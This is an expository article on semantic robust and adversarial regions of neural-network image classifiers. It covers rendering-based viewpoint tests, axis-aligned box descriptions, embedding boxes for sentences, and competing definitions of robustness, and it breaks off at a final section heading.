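# Semantic robust and adversarial regions of neural network classifiers, and their description by axis-aligned boxes

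## Classifiers, images and the parameters that generate them

A semantic robust region of an image classifier is a range of some meaningful quantity, such as the angle from which a camera views an object, over which the classifier labels the object correctly. A semantic adversarial region is a range over which it mislabels the same object. Researchers usually describe both as boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. The subject grew out of the study of adversarial examples, which are single images that a classifier gets wrong. *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hamdi and Ghanem, 2019) formulated the search for such regions as an explicit mathematical problem, and most of the notation below comes from that paper.

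### What a classifier computes

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer stores the picture as numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a greyscale image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. If there are m values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the picture is a point in the m-dimensional cube [0,1]ᵐ, which is the classifier's input space. The dimension is large even for small pictures. A 28 by 28 greyscale image from MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, has 784 dimensions, and a 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528. Nearly every point in the cube looks like television static, and recognisable pictures take up a tiny part of it.

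Modern classifiers are neural networks: long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose constants an automatic procedure has adjusted on a large set of labelled examples. For a list of K labels the network first computes K raw scores, s₁ to s_K, which can be any real numbers. A last step called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

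softmax value of label j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K)).

Softmax turns raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three labels into roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier returns the label with the largest value, and that value is its softmax confidence. The formula does not guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, although people often read the confidence as a probability. A network can be wrong at a confidence close to 1.

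### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that tiny changes to a picture's pixels can make a neural network misclassify it, even though the picture still shows the same object. They took a correctly classified picture x and looked for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, such that the classifier gives x + r a chosen wrong label and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine. For every network and every picture they tried, they found a misclassified picture that people could hardly tell from the original. On AlexNet, an early network for photographs, the average change over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 per pixel on the scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image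 file. They named such pictures adversarial examples. The term now covers any single input that the classifier gets wrong and that is close to a correctly classified one or means the same to a person.

Random noise is far less effective at fooling a classifier than changes computed for that purpose. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits until people could barely read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Computed changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples therefore lie in pockets of the input space that random sampling around an image is unlikely to hit, so finding them takes a directed search.

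The direction usually comes from the gradient, which lists how fast the classifier's error grows as each pixel value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a fast method that moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the error. They attributed the weakness to networks behaving largely linearly. When an output is close to a weighted sum of many thousands of pixel values, many thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output. In the best-known illustration, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and a slightly altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. An attacker without access to the gradient can submit altered pictures repeatedly and use the returned scores as a guide. All these methods are called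 pointwise search, and each outputs a single picture that the classifier gets wrong. Many attacks, defences and attempted explanations have followed, including, recently, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### From pixels to parameters

Hamdi and Ghanem object that pixel-level attacks rarely occur by accident. No camera produces the pattern of tiny changes that an optimiser computes. But cameras move and lighting changes, and even a small movement can alter thousands of pixel values by large amounts. Szegedy and colleagues had already noted that images of one object from different viewpoints lie relatively far apart in pixel space but share the same label. A search that stays close to the original image will therefore never reach an image taken from a very different viewpoint.

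A different space suits these changes better. In computer graphics, a renderer is a program that takes a three-dimensional model of an object and a description of the scene and produces a picture. If the camera always points at the object from a fixed distance, the description needs only two angles. The azimuth is the camera's angle around the object, and the elevation is its angle above the horizontal plane. Such quantities are called semantic parameters because people recognise what they mean and they determine how the picture looks. The semantic space, written Ω, is the set of all parameter values under study. In Hamdi and Ghanem's experiments, it is a rectangle with azimuth from 0° to 360° and elevation from −10° to 90°.

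Joining the renderer to the classifier gives the function on which everything later depends:

f(u) = C_z(R(S_z, u)).

Its symbols, from the inside out, are these:

- u is a list of n semantic parameters, (u₁, …, uₙ), and so a point of Ω. With azimuth and elevation, n is 2.
- z is the true class of the object, for instance "teapot".
- S_z is the shape, a three-dimensional model of one particular object of class z.
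- R is the renderer, and R(S_z, u) is the picture of that object under the parameters u.
- C_z is the softmax value that the classifier C gives to the class z.

The shape and the class stay fixed and only u varies. The result f(u), between 0 and 1, is the confidence in the correct answer, and f is the confidence function. A low value does not necessarily mean an error, since 0.3 can still be the highest of a thousand softmax values. With a thousand labels, a value below 0.001 means that some other label has a higher value. The function depends on the renderer and the object model as well as the network, so a poor rendering can lower f for reasons that have little to do with viewing angle. Hamdi and Ghanem reduced that risk by keeping only shapes that the classifier could recognise somewhere in Ω.

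When the azimuth and elevation each vary over an interval, the parameters fill a flat rectangle, and the corresponding images form a thin curved sheet in the input space. Each image depends on only two numbers, so the sheet is at most two-dimensional, however many pixels the images have, and it has zero volume in pixel space. *Learning Pose Image Manifolds Using Geometry-Preserving GANs and Elasticae* (Liang, Turaga and Srivastava, 2023) makes the same point for full rotation in space, which has three degrees of freedom, so the images of a rigid object in all its orientations form a set of dimension at most three. Symmetry can lower the dimension. For example, a plain round bowl looks the same from every azimuth.

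The sheet of images also bends. Beaudett, Liang and Srivastava (2025), in *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects*, rendered computer models of chairs, cars and other objects, then looked for low-dimensional spaces that would hold the pictures without distorting the distances between them. Turning an object about one axis produces a closed loop of pictures, which one number is enough to index. Yet they chose eight dimensions to hold the loop with little distortion, and 32 for the full set of rotations. Liang and colleagues report a practical sign of the same bending. When two views are about 5° apart, most ways of blending them give an acceptable intermediate view, but when they are 30° or 40° apart, the blend has to follow the shape of the sheet. A straight average of two such views superimposes them, so a pot with one handle appears to have two faint ones.

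A box in pixel space is very different. It lets each pixel vary independently within its own range. The smallest pixel box that contains the views of a teapot between 30° and 70° azimuth also contains images whose odd rows come from one view and whose even rows come from another, along with an enormous number of other patterns that no camera could record. A statement about every point in that box would mostly be about such patterns. A small pixel box around one view contains only a small fraction of the teapot's views, so neither box can replace a box of viewing angles.

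### The teapot and the semantic map

Hamdi and Ghanem's first example is a teapot model, which they rendered at 180 azimuths spaced two degrees apart. They passed each image to InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its confidence in "teapot" is about 100% at some azimuths but falls to almost 0% after a small further turn of the camera. The other ImageNet networks they plotted also show drops in confidence. Members of the laboratory named the object from every angle, but this comparison is informal, and the paper gives no number of viewers and no time limit.

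Later evidence supports the contrast between people and networks, with qualifications. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) found that people were excellent at the task, while a range of more recent vision networks were brittle. Most of the large vision-language models it tested were also brittle, but Gemini was highly robust. When people saw each picture only briefly, their performance fell to the level of the networks. Robot-control models are also sensitive to viewpoint. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which changes to the camera cut their success rate from over 90% to below 30%.

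A semantic map plots the confidence function over a grid that covers the semantic space. The teapot curve is the simplest case, with only one parameter. With two parameters, the map is a coloured rectangle in which one colour marks the combinations of azimuth and elevation where confidence is high and another marks those where it is low. Each grid point requires one rendering and one run of the network. Hamdi and Ghanem needed about 4,000 runs per shape and network for their two-angle maps, which corresponds to steps of three degrees in each direction. For 100 shapes and four networks, the total was 1.6 million runs, a small workload for a graphics processor.

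The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If each of n parameters takes N values, testing every combination requires Nⁿ runs. A picture depends on the viewing angle, but also on the camera's distance, the position and strength of a lamp, and other parameters, so n can easily reach 8. With 180 values for each of the 8 parameters, the figure that Hamdi and Ghanem use, the grid has 180⁸, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸, points. A machine that evaluated a million points per second would need about 35,000 years. A coarser grid needs fewer runs but can miss narrow failures, and even the fine teapot curve doesn't show what happens between samples.

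### Boxes

A cheaper description gives up the full map and records only where a region begins and ends. With one parameter this is an interval: azimuths from a to b. With two parameters, take an interval for each and keep every combination. The result is a rectangle whose sides run parallel to the axes of the plot,

a₁ ≤ u₁ ≤ b₁ and a₂ ≤ u₂ ≤ b₂,

and its area is (b₁ − a₁)(b₂ − a₂). Azimuths from 30° to 70° together with elevations from 10° to 35° make a rectangle of 40 × 25 = 1,000 square degrees. The semantic space of Hamdi and Ghanem measures 360 × 100 = 36,000 square degrees, so this rectangle takes up a little under 3% of it. "Axis-aligned" means that the rectangle has no tilt. The permitted elevations are the same at every permitted azimuth.

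In n dimensions an axis-aligned box, or hyper-rectangle, is the set of all points u for which aᵢ ≤ uᵢ ≤ bᵢ holds for every i from 1 to n. The list a = (a₁, …, aₙ) holds its lower bounds and b = (b₁, …, bₙ) its upper bounds, and these 2n numbers fix the box completely. Its volume is the product of its side lengths,

(b₁ − a₁)(b₂ − a₂) … (bₙ − aₙ).

Hamdi and Ghanem define "volume" as this product divided by 2ⁿ. Dividing by 2ⁿ, the number of corners of a box, turns a sum over the corners into an average, which simplifies their later formulas. It also makes their volume four times smaller than the ordinary area in two dimensions and 256 times smaller than the ordinary volume in eight, so two volumes can be compared only if both use the same convention.

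A box over eight parameters thus takes sixteen numbers to describe, whereas a map takes 10¹⁸. Pointwise search requires even less, but it returns only a single value of u. If it returns one azimuth at which InceptionV3 fails to recognize the teapot, the failure might cover half a degree, which a moving camera passes in an instant, or a whole side of the pot. That single image doesn't show how far the failure extends in each parameter before the classifier is correct again.

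## What makes a region semantic

A region is semantic if its coordinates mean something to people and the true class is the same at every point in it. For example, "azimuth from 30° to 70°" describes a situation somebody could recognise or arrange. The second condition is called label preservation. Neither condition implies the other. A very small box around one photograph in pixel space preserves the label, but its coordinates are the brightness values of individual pixels, which mean nothing to people. The rotation angle of a handwritten 6 is a meaningful coordinate, but a region that includes a half turn does not preserve the label, because the 6 becomes a 9.

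In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Seshia, Jha and Dreossi make a practical case for meaningful coordinates, arguing that a network should be tested on changes its application can produce. Their example is an automatic emergency brake that detects obstacles with a camera and a neural network, and their coordinates are the position of a car in the scene and the brightness of the picture. If the network fails over some range of these values, an engineer can ask whether those values would occur on a real road and whether the vehicle would then stop too late. Seshia and colleagues still consider arbitrary pixel changes worth studying where there may be an attacker, but they give priority to meaningful changes.

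Label preservation has to be checked against a source other than the network. If the network's output defined what a picture shows, the network could never be wrong and no region could be adversarial.

### Who decides the true class

When images are rendered, the correct label can be taken from the object itself. The shape S_z is a model of a teapot from every camera position. But a picture may not show the object's class. For example, a classifier can reasonably fail to recognize a teapot photographed in the dark. A fair test therefore also needs pictures from which a viewer can tell the class, and only people can establish that.

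Hamdi and Ghanem's only human evidence on this point is their laboratory's informal check of a single teapot. In their one-angle sweeps, the camera circles at a fixed elevation of 35°. Their two-angle maps use about 400,000 pictures of 100 shapes, for which they report no human check. They used a network to choose the shapes, requiring an average ResNet score of 0.1 over the semantic space. Viewers who have just seen a teapot from one side also know what to expect from the next. Ollikka describes this carry-over between views as heavy, which is why people in that experiment saw each object in only one pose. The lab's check supports the claim that a teapot on that one circle stays recognisable to somebody who knows it is there, but it is little evidence about the other 99 shapes or views from straight above.

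Ollikka's experiment provides better evidence. Together, 24 people judged 147 renderings of 51 kinds of object, some upright and some turned at random in three dimensions. For each picture, they chose between the right name and a wrong one that a strong network had ranked highly. With unlimited time, people chose correctly for 98.9% of the turned objects, taking about two seconds on average. Five vision networks averaged 67.1% on the same choice, where guessing would give 50%. People scored 88.4% when they saw the picture for 150 milliseconds and 69.8% when they saw it for 40 milliseconds. The best of the vision-language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024, reached 97.7%.

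So most random poses preserve the label for a person with time to think, though the experiment's design favours that result. The researchers picked objects with a clear upright position and dropped wrong names that a non-specialist might confuse with the right one, such as labrador for golden retriever. People also chose between two names, so somebody puzzled by an odd shape might work it out on reading "stretcher" and "matchstick". The score of 98.9% shows that the pictures contain enough information to reject one wrong name, which is an easier task than choosing among a classifier's thousand labels.

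### Coordinates for pictures

Renderer parameters are the clearest coordinates available, because whoever writes the scene description knows what each number does. Two angles are a small set of such coordinates. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, describe the camera by ten numbers (its position, the point it aims at, its upward direction and its field of view) and each lamp by eleven, so a scene with one to four lamps has between 21 and 54 coordinates. Some are less meaningful than others. Most people can imagine walking 40° around a chair, but few can imagine raising the second coordinate of the camera's target by 0.3. Madan and colleagues also restricted the ranges to keep the object in the frame and well lit, since the label would not apply to an image in which the object could not be seen.

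Geometric changes of a flat image need no three-dimensional model. To rotate a picture by an angle θ about its centre, a program gives each position (x, y) of the new picture the brightness that the old one has at

(x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ),

and blends neighbouring pixels when that point falls between them. Scaling by a factor s reads from (x/s, y/s). Shearing by k, which makes an upright rectangle lean over, reads from (x − ky, y). Ranges of θ, s and k together form a three-dimensional box, and verifiers can prove statements about such boxes. The method works on any photograph but can never reveal another side of the object. Its advantage is that small changes preserve the label beyond dispute. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shows DINOv2 and Open-CLIP, two large vision models, giving inconsistent results on pictures that differ by a shift of a single pixel. No human judge is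 necessary there.

Weather and facial expression have no formula of this kind, so researchers take their coordinates from a generative model, a network that has learned to turn a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. Write G for this network, c for the code of one face, and d for a direction in which faces begin to smile. Then G(c + ud) is a family of pictures with one semantic parameter, the number u. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* that the generative model needs plenty of training pictures that show the variation in question. The meaning of d is also learned rather than designed, so a direction that adds a smile may also make the face look ten years older. Nothing in the formula keeps the person the same, so somebody has to check the pictures for unintended changes.

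### Boxes around sentences

Text has no equivalent of camera position that researchers can vary, so they use an embedding, a function E (itself a neural network) that turns a sentence into a list of m numbers and ideally places sentences of similar meaning close together. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) build a box from the embedding as follows.

1. Take a sentence and produce variants of it, by misspelling words, deleting or reordering them, or having a language model rephrase the whole.
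2. Embed the original and all the variants, which gives points x¹, …, x^q in m dimensions.
3. For each coordinate j, let aⱼ be the smallest of the values x¹ⱼ, …, x^qⱼ and bⱼ the largest.

These bounds give the smallest axis-aligned box around the points. One example starts from "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and adds six variants, such as "Can u tell me if you is a chatbot?", so seven points determine the box. The purpose is legal as well as technical, because some laws forbid chatbots to mislead people about being artificial, and a system subject to those laws must recognise the question in any wording.

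Strictly, such a box fails the condition on coordinates, because a single coordinate of an embedding has no meaning that a person can read. The box gets its meaning only from the sentences that someone chose to put inside it. Casadio and colleagues rotate the space before they draw the box, so that its sides follow the directions in which the points vary most and it fits more tightly. Such a rotation would make azimuth and elevation unreadable by mixing them, but it does no harm here because the embedding coordinates were already unreadable.

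The embedding gap is Casadio and colleagues' term for the mismatch between the box and the set of sentences with the same meaning. The box is continuous, but sentences are isolated points, so only a tiny fraction of the vectors inside the box correspond to any sentence. E has no inverse, so we can't turn a point in the box back into a sentence.

Real paraphrases can easily fall outside the box, because a new paraphrase is inside only if all m of its coordinates lie within the bounds. If it arose in the same way as the seven sentences that fixed the box, it is equally likely to take each of the eight ranks on any one coordinate, so it lies between the extremes with probability 6/8, or 75%. If the coordinates were independent, it would lie within the bounds on all of ten coordinates about 6% of the time, and on all of thirty about 0.02% of the time. Real coordinates are correlated, which raises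 these figures, but the probability still tends to fall as coordinates are added. Casadio and colleagues test their boxes by checking which further generated variants land inside. Boxes drawn around variants capture more of them than equal-sided cubes drawn around single sentences without regard to meaning, partly because of the boxes' size and partly because of their shape.

A region can also contain unwanted sentences. The language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the speaker is human. If a box contains that rephrasing, proving that the classifier gives one label throughout the box also proves that it mislabels the rephrasing. Casadio and colleagues left out negation for medical questions because "no pain when straightening knee" may not belong with "pain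 when straightening knee". However, a sentence can change meaning without changing class. Vicuna also turned "How long will I be contagious?" into "How many years will I be contagious?", which is a different question but still a medical one, and label preservation requires only that the class stay the same.

Two algorithms can remove known sentences of the wrong class from a box. One shrinks the box. For each sentence of the wrong class inside, it moves one side just past that sentence, choosing the side that excludes the fewest sentences of the right class. The other splits the sentences into clusters and draws a smaller box around each. Neither can exclude a sentence that is missing from the collection. Even for sentences in the collection, researchers must decide what the true class is. Of the 6,800 queries about being a robot, 680 are labelled "ambiguous", and Casadio and colleagues count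 them as genuine questions as a precaution.

### Directions of meaning in a vision-language model

A vision-language model embeds pictures and texts in one shared space, as vectors of length 1. It classifies a picture by comparing its vector with those of texts such as "a photo of a gyoza" and choosing the text at the smallest angle. Yang and colleagues use the same geometry to make a coordinate out of words. They take two prompts that differ in one attribute, for instance "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", and their vectors span a plane. They split the picture's vector z into a part in this plane, of length r, and a part z⊥ at right angles to it. Then they turn only the part in the plane:

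γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥,

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane and e₁ points towards the first prompt. The angle φ measures how triangular the gyoza has become, and a region is an interval of φ. Since every label boundary has an exact equation in φ, the points where the prediction changes can be computed rather than searched for.

In Yang and colleagues' leading example, the prediction remains "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and then changes to "samosa". Whether this is an error depends on whether a triangular gyoza is still a gyoza. The dataset images closest to the end of the path are labeled "samosa", and when Yang and colleagues make a samosa rounder, the prediction changes to "gyoza". They treat these changes as plausible, and as a sign that the direction follows real variation in shape. On that reading, the true class changes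 along the path and the prediction should change with it. The interval therefore shows where the prediction is constant, but a person still has to judge whether it should be.

The coordinate also depends on the model under test, because the model's text vectors define "triangular". As a check, Yang and colleagues collected real pictures showing a given change and measured the share of the path through them on which the label stays constant. They compared this with the same share for the path defined by words. The two shares differed by 26.8 percentage points on average for the viewpoint of aircraft and by zero for the viewpoint of pets, though a zero can also mean that no prediction changed on either path. The model also ordered the real pictures, so the comparison is not fully independent of it.

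### Hard cases

Even along a flawless coordinate, the correct label can change, as it does when a 6 is rotated. Near 0° the picture shows a 6, near 180° a 9, and somewhere around a quarter turn readers will disagree or decline to answer. A classifier that switches from 6 to 9 on the way is correct, but its confidence f for class 6 drops to almost zero, so an algorithm with access only to f will report a large adversarial region. Resolving the disagreement near a quarter turn requires context beyond the picture, such as the line that makers of numbered balls put under the digit.

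A cup remains a cup from every angle, but some views hide the evidence for its class. Take a cup 8 cm wide with a thin handle that sticks out 2.5 cm, seen level from a distance. The body hides the handle whenever the camera is within about 38° of the point directly opposite the handle, a range of 76°, or about a fifth of the full circle. In that range the picture could equally well show a tumbler, so a sensible classifier would divide its confidence among several labels, and a low value of f would not be a fault. The nearest human evidence comes from Ollikka, where hidden signature details, such as the face of a watch, seemed to make recognition harder for people who saw the picture only briefly. The effect of a hidden handle would also depend on the labels offered, because a viewer could still tell a cup from a matchstick but might be unable to tell it from a tumbler.

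People might well recognise a teapot seen from directly below, but this would have to be tested. From far away, its outline is the mirror image of the outline from directly above, so the spout and the handle still stick out on either side and only the lid is lost. Hamdi and Ghanem avoid this question by stopping at 10° below the horizontal. They do include the view from directly above, where changing the azimuth only rotates the image instead of showing another side of the pot.

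In all three cases, researchers should have people mark where the class is clear, where it has changed and where nobody can tell. They should do this before running the network, because if they draw these limits after seeing the results, they can exclude any failure they find inconvenient. They should then look for adversarial regions only where the class is clear.

### The renderer, the data or the network

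Even when people agree on the class, a failure on a rendered picture can have several causes. The rendering may look unlike a photograph, with plain surfaces and no background. The training pictures may include hardly any cups seen from above. Or the network may have had adequate examples and still learned the wrong rule. Hamdi and Ghanem concede that they cannot distinguish a fault in the network's structure or training from bias in the data, although they average their maps over several networks to look for gaps in ImageNet.

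One can isolate the effect of the renderer by keeping it fixed and changing only the pose. The five networks in Ollikka's experiment chose correctly for 99.6% of the upright renderings and for 91% to 100% of those turned by 10°, so their fall to 67.1% on unusual poses cannot come from the synthetic look alone. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) applies the same principle by starting from objects that networks already classify well in a standard pose and ideal light. The renderer and the pose could still have a combined effect, since a missing texture may be harmless while the shape is obvious but very harmful once an unusual pose obscures it.

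*OOD-CV-v2* (2023) tests networks on real photographs, so rendering cannot explain their errors. One factor in each photograph, such as pose, texture or weather, differs from the training data, and the accuracy of both main types of vision network drops. Gaps in the training data could still explain the drop, because the benchmark consists of conditions that the training set lacks.

Madan and colleagues tested both explanations by training networks on about half a million renderings and testing them on new ones from the same renderer, with camera and light drawn uniformly from the same ranges. Starting from pictures that a ResNet18 network classified correctly, they searched nearby camera settings and found an error in 71% of cases, after an average change of 1.83% of the camera's range. Changes of lighting produced an error in 42% of cases. Neither an unfamiliar renderer nor a missing range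 of views can explain these failures. The errors also showed no clear pattern across camera positions, whereas gaps in the data should concentrate them at the missing views. But the networks were only 58% to 82% accurate, so errors close to correctly classified pictures are unsurprising. Half a million pictures are also sparse in a space of 21 or more dimensions, so too little data could still explain the failures even though no range of views was missing.

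Two further experiments would narrow down the cause of the failures in a particular region. Photographing a real teapot from the angles at which the network misclassifies its rendering would show whether the renderer causes the failures. Retraining the network with many more views from those angles would show whether the cause is too few training examples, because if the network still fails, the cause must be the network or the way it learns.

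## When a region is robust and when it is adversarial

A classifier seldom behaves the same way at every point in a box of viewing angles, so calling the box robust requires deciding how much failure to tolerate inside it. Researchers have required a minimum average confidence, the right label at every point, or mistakes on no more than a small share of the points, and a box that passes one of these tests can fail another.

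### Three definitions of a robust region

Hamdi and Ghanem use the average. They start from a point u₀ and call a box D that contains it robust if

E[f(u)] ≥ 1 − ε_m and Var[f(u)] ≤ ε_v.

Here E is the mean of the confidence over points spread evenly through D, Var is its variance, and ε_m and ε_v are small thresholds. The variance condition limits how much the confidence varies within the box. The paper's listed experimental settings don't include a value for either threshold. The examples below use ε_m = 0.05 and ε_v = 0.03, so a box's mean confidence must be at least 0.95.

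The universal definition ignores confidence and requires the right label at every point of D. In terms of the raw scores s₁ to s_K that the network computes before softmax, let the margin be

M(u) = (largest score of any wrong label) − (score of the true label z).

The box is robust if M(u) < 0 for every u in D. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same margin to decide whether an attack succeeded, and counts a tie as a success.

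The fractional definition requires M(u) < 0 on all of D except for a share κ of its volume. Researchers who study small pixel changes call this probabilistic robustness. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) states it for a uniform distribution over a small ball around one input, with κ between 0 and 1/2. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) allows other distributions. The choice of distribution also matters for viewing angles. A classifier that fails at every elevation above 80° fails on 10% of the area of Hamdi and Ghanem's semantic space, but a doorbell camera almost never records anything from those elevations.

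The argument for the fractional definition is that it avoids two extremes. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), training for average performance gives accurate but brittle classifiers, while training against the worst case gives robust but conservative ones. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* adds that the worst case matters mainly where somebody may be attacking the system. An attacker who can choose the viewing angle will choose one where the classifier fails, so a small κ gives no protection there. *Get Global Guarantees* raises another objection, that a finite sample cannot establish the failing share itself, only that the share is probably small.

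Other definitions fall on a continuum between the average case and the worst case, as in the 2021 work by Rice and colleagues that *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) cites. One way to build such a continuum is to average the q-th power of the shortfall 1 − f(u) over the box and take the q-th root. For q = 1 this is the mean shortfall, and as q grows it approaches the largest shortfall in the box.

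### How the definitions come apart

The earlier box of 40° by 25° covers 1,000 square degrees. If f is 0.99 on 97% of it and 0.01 on the other 3%, where the classifier returns a wrong label, the mean is 0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01 ≈ 0.961 and the variance is 0.97 × 0.03 × 0.98² ≈ 0.028. The box then passes the average test but fails the universal one. The mean and variance would be the same whether the failing 3% were a single patch of 6° by 5°, a strip 1.2° wide at every elevation, or a thousand scattered specks. The shortfall of this box on the continuum just described is 0.04 for q = 1, 0.70 for q = 10 and 0.96 for q = 100.

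Two other boxes show further disagreements:

| Confidence in the box | Mean | Variance | Average test | Fractional test (κ = 0.05) | Universal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on 97%; 0.01 and wrong on 3% | 0.961 | 0.028 | passes | passes | fails |
| 1 on 92%; 0.45 and wrong on 8% | 0.956 | 0.022 | passes | fails | fails |
| 0.4 everywhere, always right | 0.4 | 0 | fails | passes | passes |

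In the last box, no other label gets more than, say, 0.3, so the classifier is never wrong there, but its mean confidence is far below 0.95. A region can therefore pass the universal test and fail the average test.

The average test also limits the share of the box where the classifier fails. The shortfall 1 − f is never negative, so by Markov's inequality, the share of the box where the shortfall is at least t is at most the mean shortfall divided by t. With a mean shortfall of 0.05 and t = 1/2, f is one half or less on at most 0.05/0.5 = 10% of the box. A label with more than half of the total confidence ranks above all the others, so the classifier can only be wrong where f ≤ 1/2. Passing the average test with threshold ε_m therefore guarantees passing the fractional test with κ = 2ε_m. Markov's bound cannot be improved using the mean alone, since a box with f = 1 on 90% of its volume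 and f = 1/2 on the other 10% has a mean of 0.95.

A strict variance threshold improves the limit. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's, says that the share with f ≤ 1/2 is at most

ε_v / (ε_v + (0.95 − 0.5)²).

This bound is about 4.7% for ε_v = 0.01 and reaches 10%, the same as the bound from the mean alone, at ε_v = 0.0225. Any looser threshold, including the 0.03 used here, therefore doesn't tighten the limit on errors.

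The average test implies the universal one only if there is a limit on how fast the confidence can change. Suppose the box is a 40° interval of azimuth and f changes by at most L per degree. If f falls to 1/2 at some point, the shortfall 1 − f around that point fills at least a triangle of height 1/2 and base 0.5/L, with area 0.125/L. A mean of 0.95 allows a total shortfall of 0.05 × 40 = 2. If L is below 0.0625, the triangle's area exceeds 2, so f cannot fall to 1/2 and the classifier is right throughout the interval. At L = 0.0625, the confidence would take at least 16° to fall from 1 to 0, and the sharp drops on the teapot curve are probably faster.

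### Robustness at a point

Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, define robustness without boxes. They call a classification robust at a point if it holds throughout some open set containing that point. These points form the topological interior of the set of points with that classification. The remaining points of the set are borderline cases, because every open set around them also contains a point with a different classification.

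If a box passes the universal test, the classification is robust at every point inside it, except possibly at points on its surface. Conversely, robustness at a point guarantees only that some neighbourhood of the point passes, and that neighbourhood may be just a millionth of a degree wide. Pichler and Tagliaferri leave for future work the question of how robust a classification is. The side lengths of a box are one measure of this.

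Pichler and Tagliaferri's definition also depends on which sets count as open. If every set is open, every classification is robust, because each point is a neighbourhood of itself. If only the empty set and the whole space are open, a classification is robust only if it holds everywhere. In one example, a classifier labels five pictures of digits as 8 and three as 7, and a person picks out three of the 8s as clear cases. The smallest family of open sets that includes the set of clear 8s consists of the empty set, the three clear 8s and the full set of eight pictures. This makes the other two 8s and all the 7s borderline. Pichler and Tagliaferri prefer human judgements of this kind to ordinary distance, under which, they argue, too many classifiers count as robust. With ordinary distance, the only borderline points are those exactly on the boundary of the region with a given label, and that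 boundary usually has no volume.

Fixing the size of the neighbourhood causes the opposite problem. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, assumes that one can change any realistic image continuously into any other through realistic images. If a label is then robust wherever it appears, meaning that all images within a fixed distance ε share it, it applies either to every image or to none. Otherwise, a chain of images, each less than ε from the next, would lead from an image with the label to one without it. But each image in the chain would share the label with the next, so the last image would have it too, a contradiction. For example, if every picture labelled 6 kept that label when turned by a further 1°, then after 180 such turns a 9 would be labelled 6.

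Hornischer concludes that requiring a fixed margin is too strong and requiring only a margin that can shrink from point to point is too weak, and sees a probabilistic version as a promising start towards an intermediate requirement. The theorem is compatible with robust boxes because a box describes robustness only within stated limits, and the places where the label changes can lie outside them.

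Pichler and Tagliaferri's definition does not depend on the true class. If a network labels a teapot "vase" over a wide range of angles, the label "vase" is robust at every point well inside that range. The same mathematics therefore covers adversarial regions, which are identified by comparing the network's label with what the picture shows.

### Regions where the classifier fails

In the average version, a box is adversarial if the mean of f is at most ε_m. Hamdi and Ghanem add a variance condition, which has a problem discussed below.

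*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) gives a much stricter definition. It requires a large connected region of inputs, produced by a set of changes to one input, and a formal proof that the region contains only adversarial examples. "Robust" in the title refers to the attack, which still works after further small changes to the picture. "Large" has no threshold, although the paper mentions regions with more than 10¹⁰⁰ points. "Connected" rules out combining two separate failures into one region, and a box is always connected. A verifier proves that one particular wrong label has the largest output at every point in the region.

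Because the definition requires a proof, it depends on the available tools. A region made up entirely of adversarial examples does not qualify if no current verifier can prove that it is. Dimitrov and colleagues also prove that the network gives the same wrong label throughout a region. If a network labels a teapot "vase" over one part of a range and "jug" over the rest, their method would need a separate proof for each part. The proof covers only the network's labels, so people still have to confirm that the pictures show a teapot.

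A box that fails the universal test for robustness is not necessarily adversarial, and the box with errors on 3% of its volume is neither. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for networks that label each pixel of a picture, for example as "road". In that paper, a pixel is robust if its label stays the same under all permitted changes to the picture, non-robust if its label changes under all of them, and unknown if it changes under only some. No pixel can be non-robust if the permitted changes include leaving the picture as it is. For the same reason, an adversarial region can never contain the correctly classified picture from which a search began.

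In practice, "unknown" also includes pixels whose status the method cannot determine. Hashemi and colleagues compute a range of possible scores for each label, and a pixel is unknown when no label's range lies entirely above the others. They also compare labels with the network's original output, so a pixel that the network mislabelled counts as robust if it keeps the same wrong label.

### Low confidence and wrong answers

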